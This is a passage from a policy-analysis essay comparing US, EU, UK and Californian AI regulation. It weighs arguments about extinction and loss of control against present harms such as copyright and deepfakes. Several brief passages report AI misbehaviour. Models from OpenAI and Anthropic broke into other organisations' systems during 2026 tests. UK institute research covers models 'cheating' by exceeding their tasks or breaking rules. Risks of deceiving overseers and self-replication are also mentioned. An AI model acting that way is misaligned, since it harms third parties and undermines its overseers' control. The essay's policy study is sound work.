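| Foreign use of American computing for cyberattacks | Proposed rules on reporting foreign customers' large training runs | Commerce, then cloud companies |
| Misuse of synthetic DNA | A screening framework, tied to research funding | Agencies, then the researchers they fund |
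| Deepfakes and sexual images | A study of labelling, detection and prevention | Commerce |
| Copyright in AI training | Recommendations to the president | The Patent and Trademark Office |
| Job losses and workplace surveillance | Reports and best practices | The Labor Department and White House economists |
| Discrimination in housing, benefits and policing | Guidance and reports, using existing civil rights law | Several agencies |

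The severe-risk provisions put the stronger new duties on AI companies, while most of the present-harm provisions told officials to study a problem or write guidance. Artists, for instance, got a promise of recommendations from officials after the Copyright Office finished its own study. Part of the reason for the difference is that discrimination and fraud were already illegal, so existing statutes supported guidance on them, whereas no statute dealt with a model that deceives its overseers.

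Even so, the reporting duty was modest. It required developers to disclose alarming test results but did not stop them from releasing the model. The order was much weaker than the moratorium the pause letter had called for.

### Did the warnings cause the order?

The laboratories never paused, and no American government imposed a moratorium. If the letters had an effect, it was on the smaller requests.

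The administration was working on AI before either letter. It published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and in February 2023 Biden ordered agencies to root out bias in their use of technology. Those measures dealt mainly with discrimination and other present harms. The order issued that autumn also covered self-replication and the evasion of human control. Neither was harming anyone in 2023, which is the best evidence that the theoretical argument influenced the order.

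It is weaker evidence that the letters themselves had an effect. The pause letter asked for tracking of capable systems and large pools of computing power, and the order provided some of both. But specialists had written for years about controlling AI through computing power, and officials could have taken the idea directly from them. The extinction statement also cannot explain Biden and Harris's meeting with the chief executives on May 4, because the statement appeared nearly four weeks later.

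ChatGPT's release could instead explain the timing. Officials could try it themselves, and GPT-4 followed within four months. The pause letter was a reaction to the race that these products had started. An administration that had already issued a bill of rights for AI would probably have signed some order in 2023 or 2024 without any talk of extinction, though that order would probably have looked more like the lower half of the table.

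It is also unclear whether officials responded to the argument or to the people making it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Turing Award winners, textbook authors and chief executives as signatories, and compares AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics. It does not explain how AI could cause extinction, so anyone persuaded by it was relying largely on the signatories' standing.

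That was not necessarily a mistake. Price recommends listening to experts about new risks, especially when the message is unwelcome. But he concedes that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had a more direct claim to expertise, since they had designed the part that failed, while AI researchers were warning about machines nobody had built. The editors of *Nature* were more suspicious of the experts' motives, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The order is some evidence against the claim about regulation, because it imposed compulsory reporting on the companies whose leaders had signed the statement.

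Meta's position also suggests that companies didn't have to believe in extinction risk to act. Its leaders had not signed the statement when the center issued its press release, yet the company joined the voluntary commitments two months later. Testing for cyber and biological misuse made sense even to people who thought extinction was a fantasy. The warnings, in large part because of the signatories' prestige, probably gave severe risks a larger place in a policy that was already coming.

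### What Trump revoked and what came back

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the online legal database Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025).

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order that had given it much of its work. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept it as the industry's contact for voluntary testing, but told it to concentrate on assessing foreign AI and on demonstrable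 risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That focus on demonstrable risks leaves less room for work on the loss of human control, which nobody could demonstrate in the same way.

Trump then brought back part of what he had abolished. In his order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he attacks the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints" but also creates a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

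This goes further than Biden's reporting rule in one respect, since that rule gave officials test results but not the model itself. But participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so biological weapons, self-replication and deception of human overseers are no longer covered. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention the renamed center.

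Trump cancelled the order's reporting rule at the same time as its provisions on workers, civil rights, consumers and deepfakes. He could certainly cancel the reporting rule with little political backlash, but unions and campaign groups backed the other provisions. If organised support protected a policy, those provisions should have done better. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that safety rules won by persuading officials collapse because no voters will defend them. The provisions with organised support may even have made the order a bigger target. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal it, complaining that it imposed left-wing ideas on AI as well as hindering innovation.

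The legal form explains the reversal better. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a statute, such as the Tennessee and California laws on digital replicas, takes a vote of the legislature. Public demand may still matter indirectly, by helping statutes pass. Signatures alone don't seem to be enough. The Future of Life Institute gathered 134,015 signatures for a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and Congress has not enacted one.

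Specialists' proposals can also outlast the rule that first contained them. In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, California's governor signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model using the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

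## The EU AI Act, where both pressures met in one law

The European Union put its rules for the most capable models into a statute, the AI Act, which no single leader can revoke as Trump revoked Biden's order. The Act also deals with some of artists' complaints. People worried about copyright and people worried about catastrophe lobbied the same legislators over the same text, so its drafts allow a closer comparison than two countries would.

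The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament each adopt their own version. All three then negotiate a final text in meetings called trilogues.

### General-purpose models before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal of April 21, 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes a scheme of prohibitions and conformity checks adapted from product safety law, with rules that varied by risk. Software for sorting job applications would count as high-risk, but the scheme had no obvious place for a language model that could sort applications and do many other tasks.

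In 2021, two years before publishing the pause letter, safety campaigners at the Future of Life Institute were already asking the EU to cover general-purpose systems. National governments had a more commercial reason to act. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can't answer for training it never saw, and according to a Council of the EU paper from late 2023, the new provisions were meant to divide responsibility more fairly between such firms and their suppliers. In the second half of 2022 the Czech government, then chairing the Council, proposed that general-purpose AI with high-risk uses should meet all the obligations of a high-risk system, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

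The Council unanimously adopted its version of the Act in December 2022 (*Taxonomy to Regulation*, 2024). ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, too late to shape a text that governments had negotiated for months. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) attributes the Act's separate track for general-purpose AI to ChatGPT, which caught European policymakers off guard. That is a fair account of the separate track, but governments had decided to regulate general-purpose AI before artists' objections or warnings about extinction made headlines.

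### Two letters in one week

Both pressures reached the Parliament in April 2023, while it was still working on its version of the Act. Forty-two German associations and unions, representing more than 140,000 authors and performers, called for tougher rules on generative AI and copyright. In the same week, twelve members of the Parliament, including the two leading its work on the Act, published a reply to the pause letter. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its core message, and promised rules specifically for foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on.

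The Parliament adopted its text in June. A new Article 28b covered every foundation model regardless of risk category, which Inside Privacy called perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Developers would have to test their models and reduce foreseeable risks. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

The summary met a demand that creators had just made, so their pressure probably helped produce it. The evidence that the pause letter had an effect is also stronger than in Washington, because the legislators writing the rules publicly said they agreed with it. But they also had the Council's draft, and would almost certainly have written something about general-purpose AI without the letter.

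Negotiators then divided the models into tiers. Taylor Wessing reported that at a trilogue on October 24, they seemed close to agreeing on stricter obligations for the most powerful models. Biden's order came six days later, so it wasn't the source of the idea of tiers, although the EU's eventual threshold is also measured in computing operations.

France, Germany and Italy nearly blocked the deal. France wanted "regulated self-regulation" instead of tough rules, and Germany and Italy backed it in a joint paper, according to Table.Media. France and Germany also had promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A further meeting on November 27 ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The final trilogue opened on December 6, and negotiators settled the matter within its first 22 hours. Agence Europe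 concluded that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the three governments' codes of conduct. The Parliament got binding rules, but the final law requires evaluation and risk reduction only for the top tier of foundation models, not for all of them as the Parliament had wanted.

That cost the theoretical argument little, since it mainly concerns the most capable models.

### What the two sets of duties require

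| | Copyright | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 53 | 51 and 55 |
| Who must comply | Developers of all general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations |
| Main duties | Adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of training content | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
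| Chapter of the Code of Practice | Copyright, with the summary on a separate official template | Safety and Security |

Article 53 helps artists enforce an opt-out, the arrangement that had angered ArtStation's users, but gives them no new right to payment. Since 2019, EU copyright law has had a text and data mining exception, which lets developers copy works for computational analysis, including AI training, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that developers now need a policy for finding and obeying those reservations. The training summary must name the developer's web crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped (smaller companies list fewer). It can show an illustrator that a crawler visited her portfolio site, but not necessarily which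 of her pictures it took.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. A model that passes the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can contest that presumption. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and society as a whole. Because the definition covers foreseeable effects, regulators can require a developer to reduce a risk before anyone is harmed. The Act's preamble also mentions models that copy themselves and problems controlling models that depart from human intent. These passages, like similar language in Biden's order, are hard to explain without the theoretical argument.

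The duty to report incidents is weaker, since it nearly always waits for harm, as Sidhu and colleagues found.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without explaining how, which could leave companies and regulators unsure what counts as enough, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*. To fill this gap, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with separate authors for its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the Code gives a company more legal certainty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means.

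Rights holders fought over the copyright chapter. Fortune (2025) reported their complaint that the March draft strictly required companies to honor only one way of refusing AI training, robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask crawlers to stay away and that crawlers often ignore. Rights holders also objected that the draft no longer required companies to disclose how they handled such refusals. The final Code commits signatories to obey robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable signals. None of these complaints concerned dangerous capabilities, and a concession on robots.txt did not weaken the safety chapter.

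By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety chapter, as it announced in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "an over-reach" (Legal60, *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*).

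xAI's choice is the clearest sign that tying the two causes together can have a cost. Had the experts written a single indivisible document, the company would have had to swallow the copyright terms or turn down the safety ones, and it might well have done the latter. The separate chapters let it keep the part it said it liked. But this shouldn't count for much as a safety gain, because Article 55 binds xAI whether it signs or not.

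Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Copyright alone can't explain the refusal, because the Commission had already said that companies could opt out of particular chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Meta could have signed only some chapters, as xAI did two weeks later, but it chose to comply with the law in its own way instead.

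### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for another year. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, described recall as the sharpest tool in the Act.

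In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, says the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a later date and separates the requests into two groups. One group, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the Office. The other, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Office asked these developers how they kept people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release.

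Article 53 covers far more companies than Article 55, and a missing summary is easier to spot from outside than bad security. The longer list of recipients therefore doesn't mean that the AI Office cares more about copyright. Copyright enforcement is also limited. The Commission will not audit training data work by work, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, Mondaq noted. Several big developers had published only vague summaries by January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

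The safety inquiries have gone further. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On November 6 the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had filed reports but that her officials still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

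Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said formal proceedings could follow in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information, and nobody has paid a fine so far. The Act exempts some research, and these models were being tested, but the sources said the intrusions could still count as a failure to assess risk.

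If the Commission proceeds, it will apply a duty that legislators agreed on more than two years before the intrusions, much as Kingdon would predict.

### Whether the creative industries helped

The argument that rights holders and safety advocates acted as allies is strongest for the last month of negotiations in 2023. Replacing binding rules with codes of conduct would have endangered both the training summary and the safety duties, so both groups had the same reason to resist. Creators were a large, organised group with members in every EU country, and their interest may have made the Parliament less willing to compromise. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on shared interests than on evidence that creators changed any government's mind. The Council had favoured rules for general-purpose AI a year earlier, and a majority of governments never joined the French position. A binding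 chapter would probably have survived without the creators, though perhaps with weaker terms.

There is less evidence that copyright crowded out safety. Legislators could require both a training summary and a safety evaluation, and the two sets of duties had different authors in the Code and mostly different recipients in the first round of enforcement. Both sets also stayed on schedule when the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the core of the 2021 proposal, to December 2027 and August 2028, and added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery.

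Since then the two campaigns have diverged further. In March 2026 the Parliament called existing law inadequate for licensing and protecting creators' work. The Commission's consultation on copyright reform, which closed on November 3, included options such as independent audits of AI developers and a legal presumption that a developer had used a work, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). Rights holders may need such a reform, because that same month an adviser to the EU's highest court wrote that the text and data mining exception generally covers the training of language models, subject to the opt-out. His opinion, which Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* summarises, does not bind the court.

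Safety groups, meanwhile, are pressing for enforcement of the existing law. The Future Society and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders in November, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell among their supporters. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, that they want the Commission to be ready to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Neither camp can easily compel enforcement. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, and that only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about its developer.

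The groups also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their models, including computing use and test results. The two causes could compete here, because the same office has to check the training summaries.

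## The United Kingdom: a safety institute, a copyright dispute and a delayed AI bill

The EU dealt with copyright and the most capable models in one law. Britain, which had left the EU before the Commission proposed that law, started with separate policies. Its government set up an institute to test frontier models in 2023 and proposed loosening copyright law for AI developers in late 2024. By June 2025 ministers were reportedly planning one bill on both subjects. No such bill has appeared, which raises the question of whether the copyright dispute kept Britain from passing a safety law.

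### How the extinction argument reached Downing Street

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, and that this had profound implications for government, jobs and national security. The government's statement after the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. All three executives signed the extinction statement the following week.

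The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) slightly oversimplifies by tracing Britain's AI Safety Institute to that meeting. Sunak's government had already promised £100 million in April for a taskforce on large AI models, and the taskforce later became the institute. It was originally meant to promote British competitiveness as much as to address danger. Over the summer it turned to testing for severe risks, and Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. The warnings therefore seem to have redirected an existing project.

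The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official letter about Sunak's later job with the AI company, describes him as its "driving force". The United States, China, the EU and more than twenty other governments signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. The declaration was not binding, but Sunak used the summit to launch the safety institute.

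No frontier model had escaped anyone's control by then, so this is one of the clearest cases of a theoretical argument producing an institution. Sunak had other reasons to host a summit, including the prestige of leading on a new technology, but they don't explain why he focused it on severe risks rather than jobs, discrimination or copyright.

### What the institute can do

The institute is a research organisation inside government that tests models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and advises ministers on the results. In April 2026 it found Anthropic's Mythos model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, and ministers quoted the finding in an open letter to businesses, Wiggin reported. The institute also studies what it calls cheating, when a model goes beyond its assigned task or breaks the rules it was given. That research suggests cheating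 could become harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

Britain's safety institute is well funded by the standards of such bodies. Its American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies about $80 million a year for the British institute.

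In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and took bias and freedom of speech off its agenda, but kept loss of control. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he told Parliament that the government had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The British institute thus dropped biased software, a harm people could already document, whereas the American institute's renaming left less room for work on loss of control.

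The institute has to ask for access to models, which is a weakness. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and the Liberal Democrat leader raised the report in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. By October the institute was testing such models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

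In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than its developer does. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to halt a release. A statute could fill many of these gaps, and could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But it might not have ended the American block, because Parliament can't make an American company defy its own government.

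### How artists stopped an exception

British law already let researchers copy works for text and data mining if their purpose was not commercial. In 2022 a Conservative government proposed allowing this for any purpose, then retreated after the creative industries objected. Labour tried again on December 17, 2024, with a consultation. Its preferred option would let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The aim was to bring Britain broadly into line with the EU, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Opponents complained, among other things, that there was no technical standard for opting out.

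Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa fronted the campaign against the AI copyright exemption. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released a silent album in protest, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). Authors had the same complaint, and in a survey of British novelists by the Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett, 59% said they knew developers had trained AI on their work without permission or payment.

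The campaign's best parliamentary opportunity was the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered matters such as digital identity services and a map of underground pipes and cables. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they had used. She wasn't trying to ban training, but argued that owners could not enforce the existing law without knowing who had copied what.

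A British bill passes between the two Houses until they agree on its text. In May and June 2025 the Lords repeatedly voted for versions of Kidron's proposal, and the Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed them each time. Kidron rewrote one version after ministers objected that it would cost public money. The Lords, who are unelected and usually yield to the Commons, gave way in June. The Act contained no disclosure duty, but it required the government to publish a report and an economic impact assessment. The government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* promised them by March 18, 2026.

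On that day Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, announced that the government no longer favoured the opt-out, which she said most of the creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected". Of the 10,112 people and organisations that answered the consultation's online survey, 88% wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's plan, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose* (2026). People chose whether to respond, so these figures reflect how well the creative industries had organised rather than public opinion, but they were probably enough for a government that wanted to drop the plan.

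The artists had stopped a change in the law but had won no new rights. Ministers have still not formally ruled out a commercial exception. When a petition asked for a legal duty to disclose training data, the government replied in August 2026 that it would look at "best practice" (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*). In October the chair of the Commons culture committee had to ask which minister was responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). In the same letter, she asked when a consultation on digital replicas, which the government had planned for the summer, would start.

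Keeping existing copyright law probably does little to slow frontier developers. The government's March report concluded that several stages of building a model in Britain would probably infringe copyright if done without rights holders' permission. But the biggest developers mostly train elsewhere, and the courts have not settled whether bringing a foreign-trained model into Britain infringes copyright, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). The Court of Appeal is expected to rule on this in 2027.

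### Was copyright the cause of the delay?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). That July the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, repeated the promise more vaguely. Kyle said in November 2024 that the bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Press reports described a short bill that would require companies to hand over their models for testing. It was not supposed to cover copyright.

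In June 2025, *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025) relayed reports that ministers now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would cover copyright and would not be ready until the following summer. The Lords were about to vote yet again on Kidron's proposal.

| When | Frontier AI bill | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | King's Speech promises legislation | No new proposal yet |
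| December 2024 | Draft due, but none appears | Consultation opens on the 17th |
| June 2025 | Ministers reportedly plan a wider, later bill | Data Act passes without a disclosure duty |
| March 2026 | Still no draft or consultation | Government abandons its preferred option |
| September 2026 | Government's AI update lists no bill | Government has set out no new policy |

The timing is evidence against copyright as the original cause of the bill's delay. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes recalls in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) that a draft was due by the end of 2024. The copyright consultation had then been open for two weeks, and the big defeats in the Lords were months away. By February 2025 newspapers were reporting that ministers had delayed the bill because they were waiting to see what the new Trump administration wanted and feared driving AI companies away.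 A year later the lawyer Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, also blamed a "Washington effect", meaning that American caution about regulation had made other governments reluctant to act.

Ministers had dropped the opt-out by March 2026 but did not then bring back the short bill, which also suggests that the quarrel over training data was not the main obstacle. Asked about AI legislation in July, a minister instead pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

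Copyright may still have lengthened the delay. Kidron had used a bill about data services to pursue her cause, and an AI bill would have suited it even better. A minister who wanted a quick law on model testing could expect months of votes on training data. Promising to deal with everything together was also a way to get the Data Bill passed. This is the best British evidence that a visible harm can obstruct a safety law, but it is inferred from how the Lords behaved. Copyright was more an excuse than a cause, and a government determined to pass its frontier bill could have done so in 2024, before the argument started.

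### ControlAI's hundred parliamentarians

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risk of extinction, briefed legislators individually and asked them to back a statement that acknowledged the risk and called for the binding rules Labour had promised. More than 100 had backed it by the end of 2025. In a debate in January 2026, a member of the Lords urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and prevent anyone from building it in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

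ControlAI then drafted a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on September 8. It would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that could seriously damage national security because it could displace or subvert human authorities. That definition depends on what a system could do once it exists, and it would be late to start enforcing a ban at that point. The bill therefore relies heavily on a power to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources developers would need to build such a system.

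Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government declined to support the ban but was considering narrower national security measures. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government support.

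The campaign has produced no enacted policy so far, but it showed that a small organisation could persuade many legislators to discuss extinction in public without first building a mass movement. Politicians risk very little by signing a statement, however. Kidron's supporters had to defeat the government in repeated votes and still did not get a statutory duty.

### What changed Burnham's mind

According to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, AI was not a priority for Burnham shortly before he took office in July 2026. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that humans had to remain in control of AI. He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. *We need to draw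 a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also announced a cabinet committee on AI and mentioned £500 million in the Budget for model testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

Burnham said his intervention came from conversations with the AI companies and other leaders, and from the institute, which he credited Sunak with creating (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The day before, the institute had warned him in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Sunak had set up the institute largely because of this theoretical argument, and it was now making the same argument to a prime minister from a different party.

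ControlAI's supporters had also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, and in September he had promised to put AI at the top of its agenda. But his proposed guardrails don't include a ban on superintelligence, and he did not mention the campaign when he explained his decision. By then he could also point to visible harm. AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and in late November a cyberattack forced the welfare ministry to take services offline. Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack.

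He did not announce a frontier AI bill. The closest bill before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October Narayan had promised to amend it to deal with loss of control and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that only the victims of an incident, and not AI companies, might have to report it, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The amendment that Burnham's office described in November would only commit the government to reviewing whether its own services should be covered.

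## California's bills on the most capable models

Britain's ministers promised a short law on frontier models but have not yet published one. California's legislature passed a bill on such models, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, although no AI disaster had happened in between. Comparing the two bills helps to show how much arguments about future systems can do to get a law passed, and whether Hollywood's support helped.

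### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered expensive retraining of those models. According to a June staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the threshold for computing operations was roughly ten times what had been used to train any existing model. The staff wrote that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

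The bill's central term was "critical harm". It meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered a model that did as much damage while acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime. Developers would have had duties at each stage:

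- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan that included tests for critical harm.
- Before release, they had to run the tests and add safeguards. They could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year. They also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

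The bill's ban on releasing dangerous models went well beyond anything in Biden's order. Developers would also have had to report a model that acted without a user's request, or whose weights escaped, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

The shutdown requirement applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled, because programmers who share open models had objected that nobody can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. It would therefore not have covered a model that had been stolen or had copied itself elsewhere, though the security rules were meant to prevent both.

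Only the Attorney General could sue over a dangerous model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, a developer could owe about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

### Who backed it and who fought it

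The committee's staff quoted both the pause letter and the extinction statement at length, and said the bill would provide effective oversight of the risk of losing control of AI. So the warnings had reached the people who advised legislators on their votes. That doesn't prove the warnings produced the bill, since the staff were explaining a measure Wiener had already written. But one of the bill's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement. The sponsors were policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, though they had no disaster to attach their proposal to. The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not extinction.

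By June the bill's supporters included AI safety groups and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. The opponents were mostly trade associations, including the state Chamber of Commerce and the Flasher Barricade Association. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses, and made developers liable for misuse they could not foresee. Another group, the Chamber of Progress, said the rules would entrench the largest developers.

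Wiener made concessions over the summer. An early draft required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, while the final bill required "reasonable care". He also dropped plans for a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic, whose complaints had prompted some of the amendments, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives.

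Opposition grew even as the bill got weaker. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1. At the end of August, the Assembly passed the final bill 48–16 and the Senate passed it 30–9. In the same week, the Senate approved AB 2602, the bill on actors' digital replicas, 37–1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). AB 2602 addressed a harm that actors already faced and was easier to pass, but it also placed almost no burden on the big AI developers.

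### What Hollywood said about severe risk

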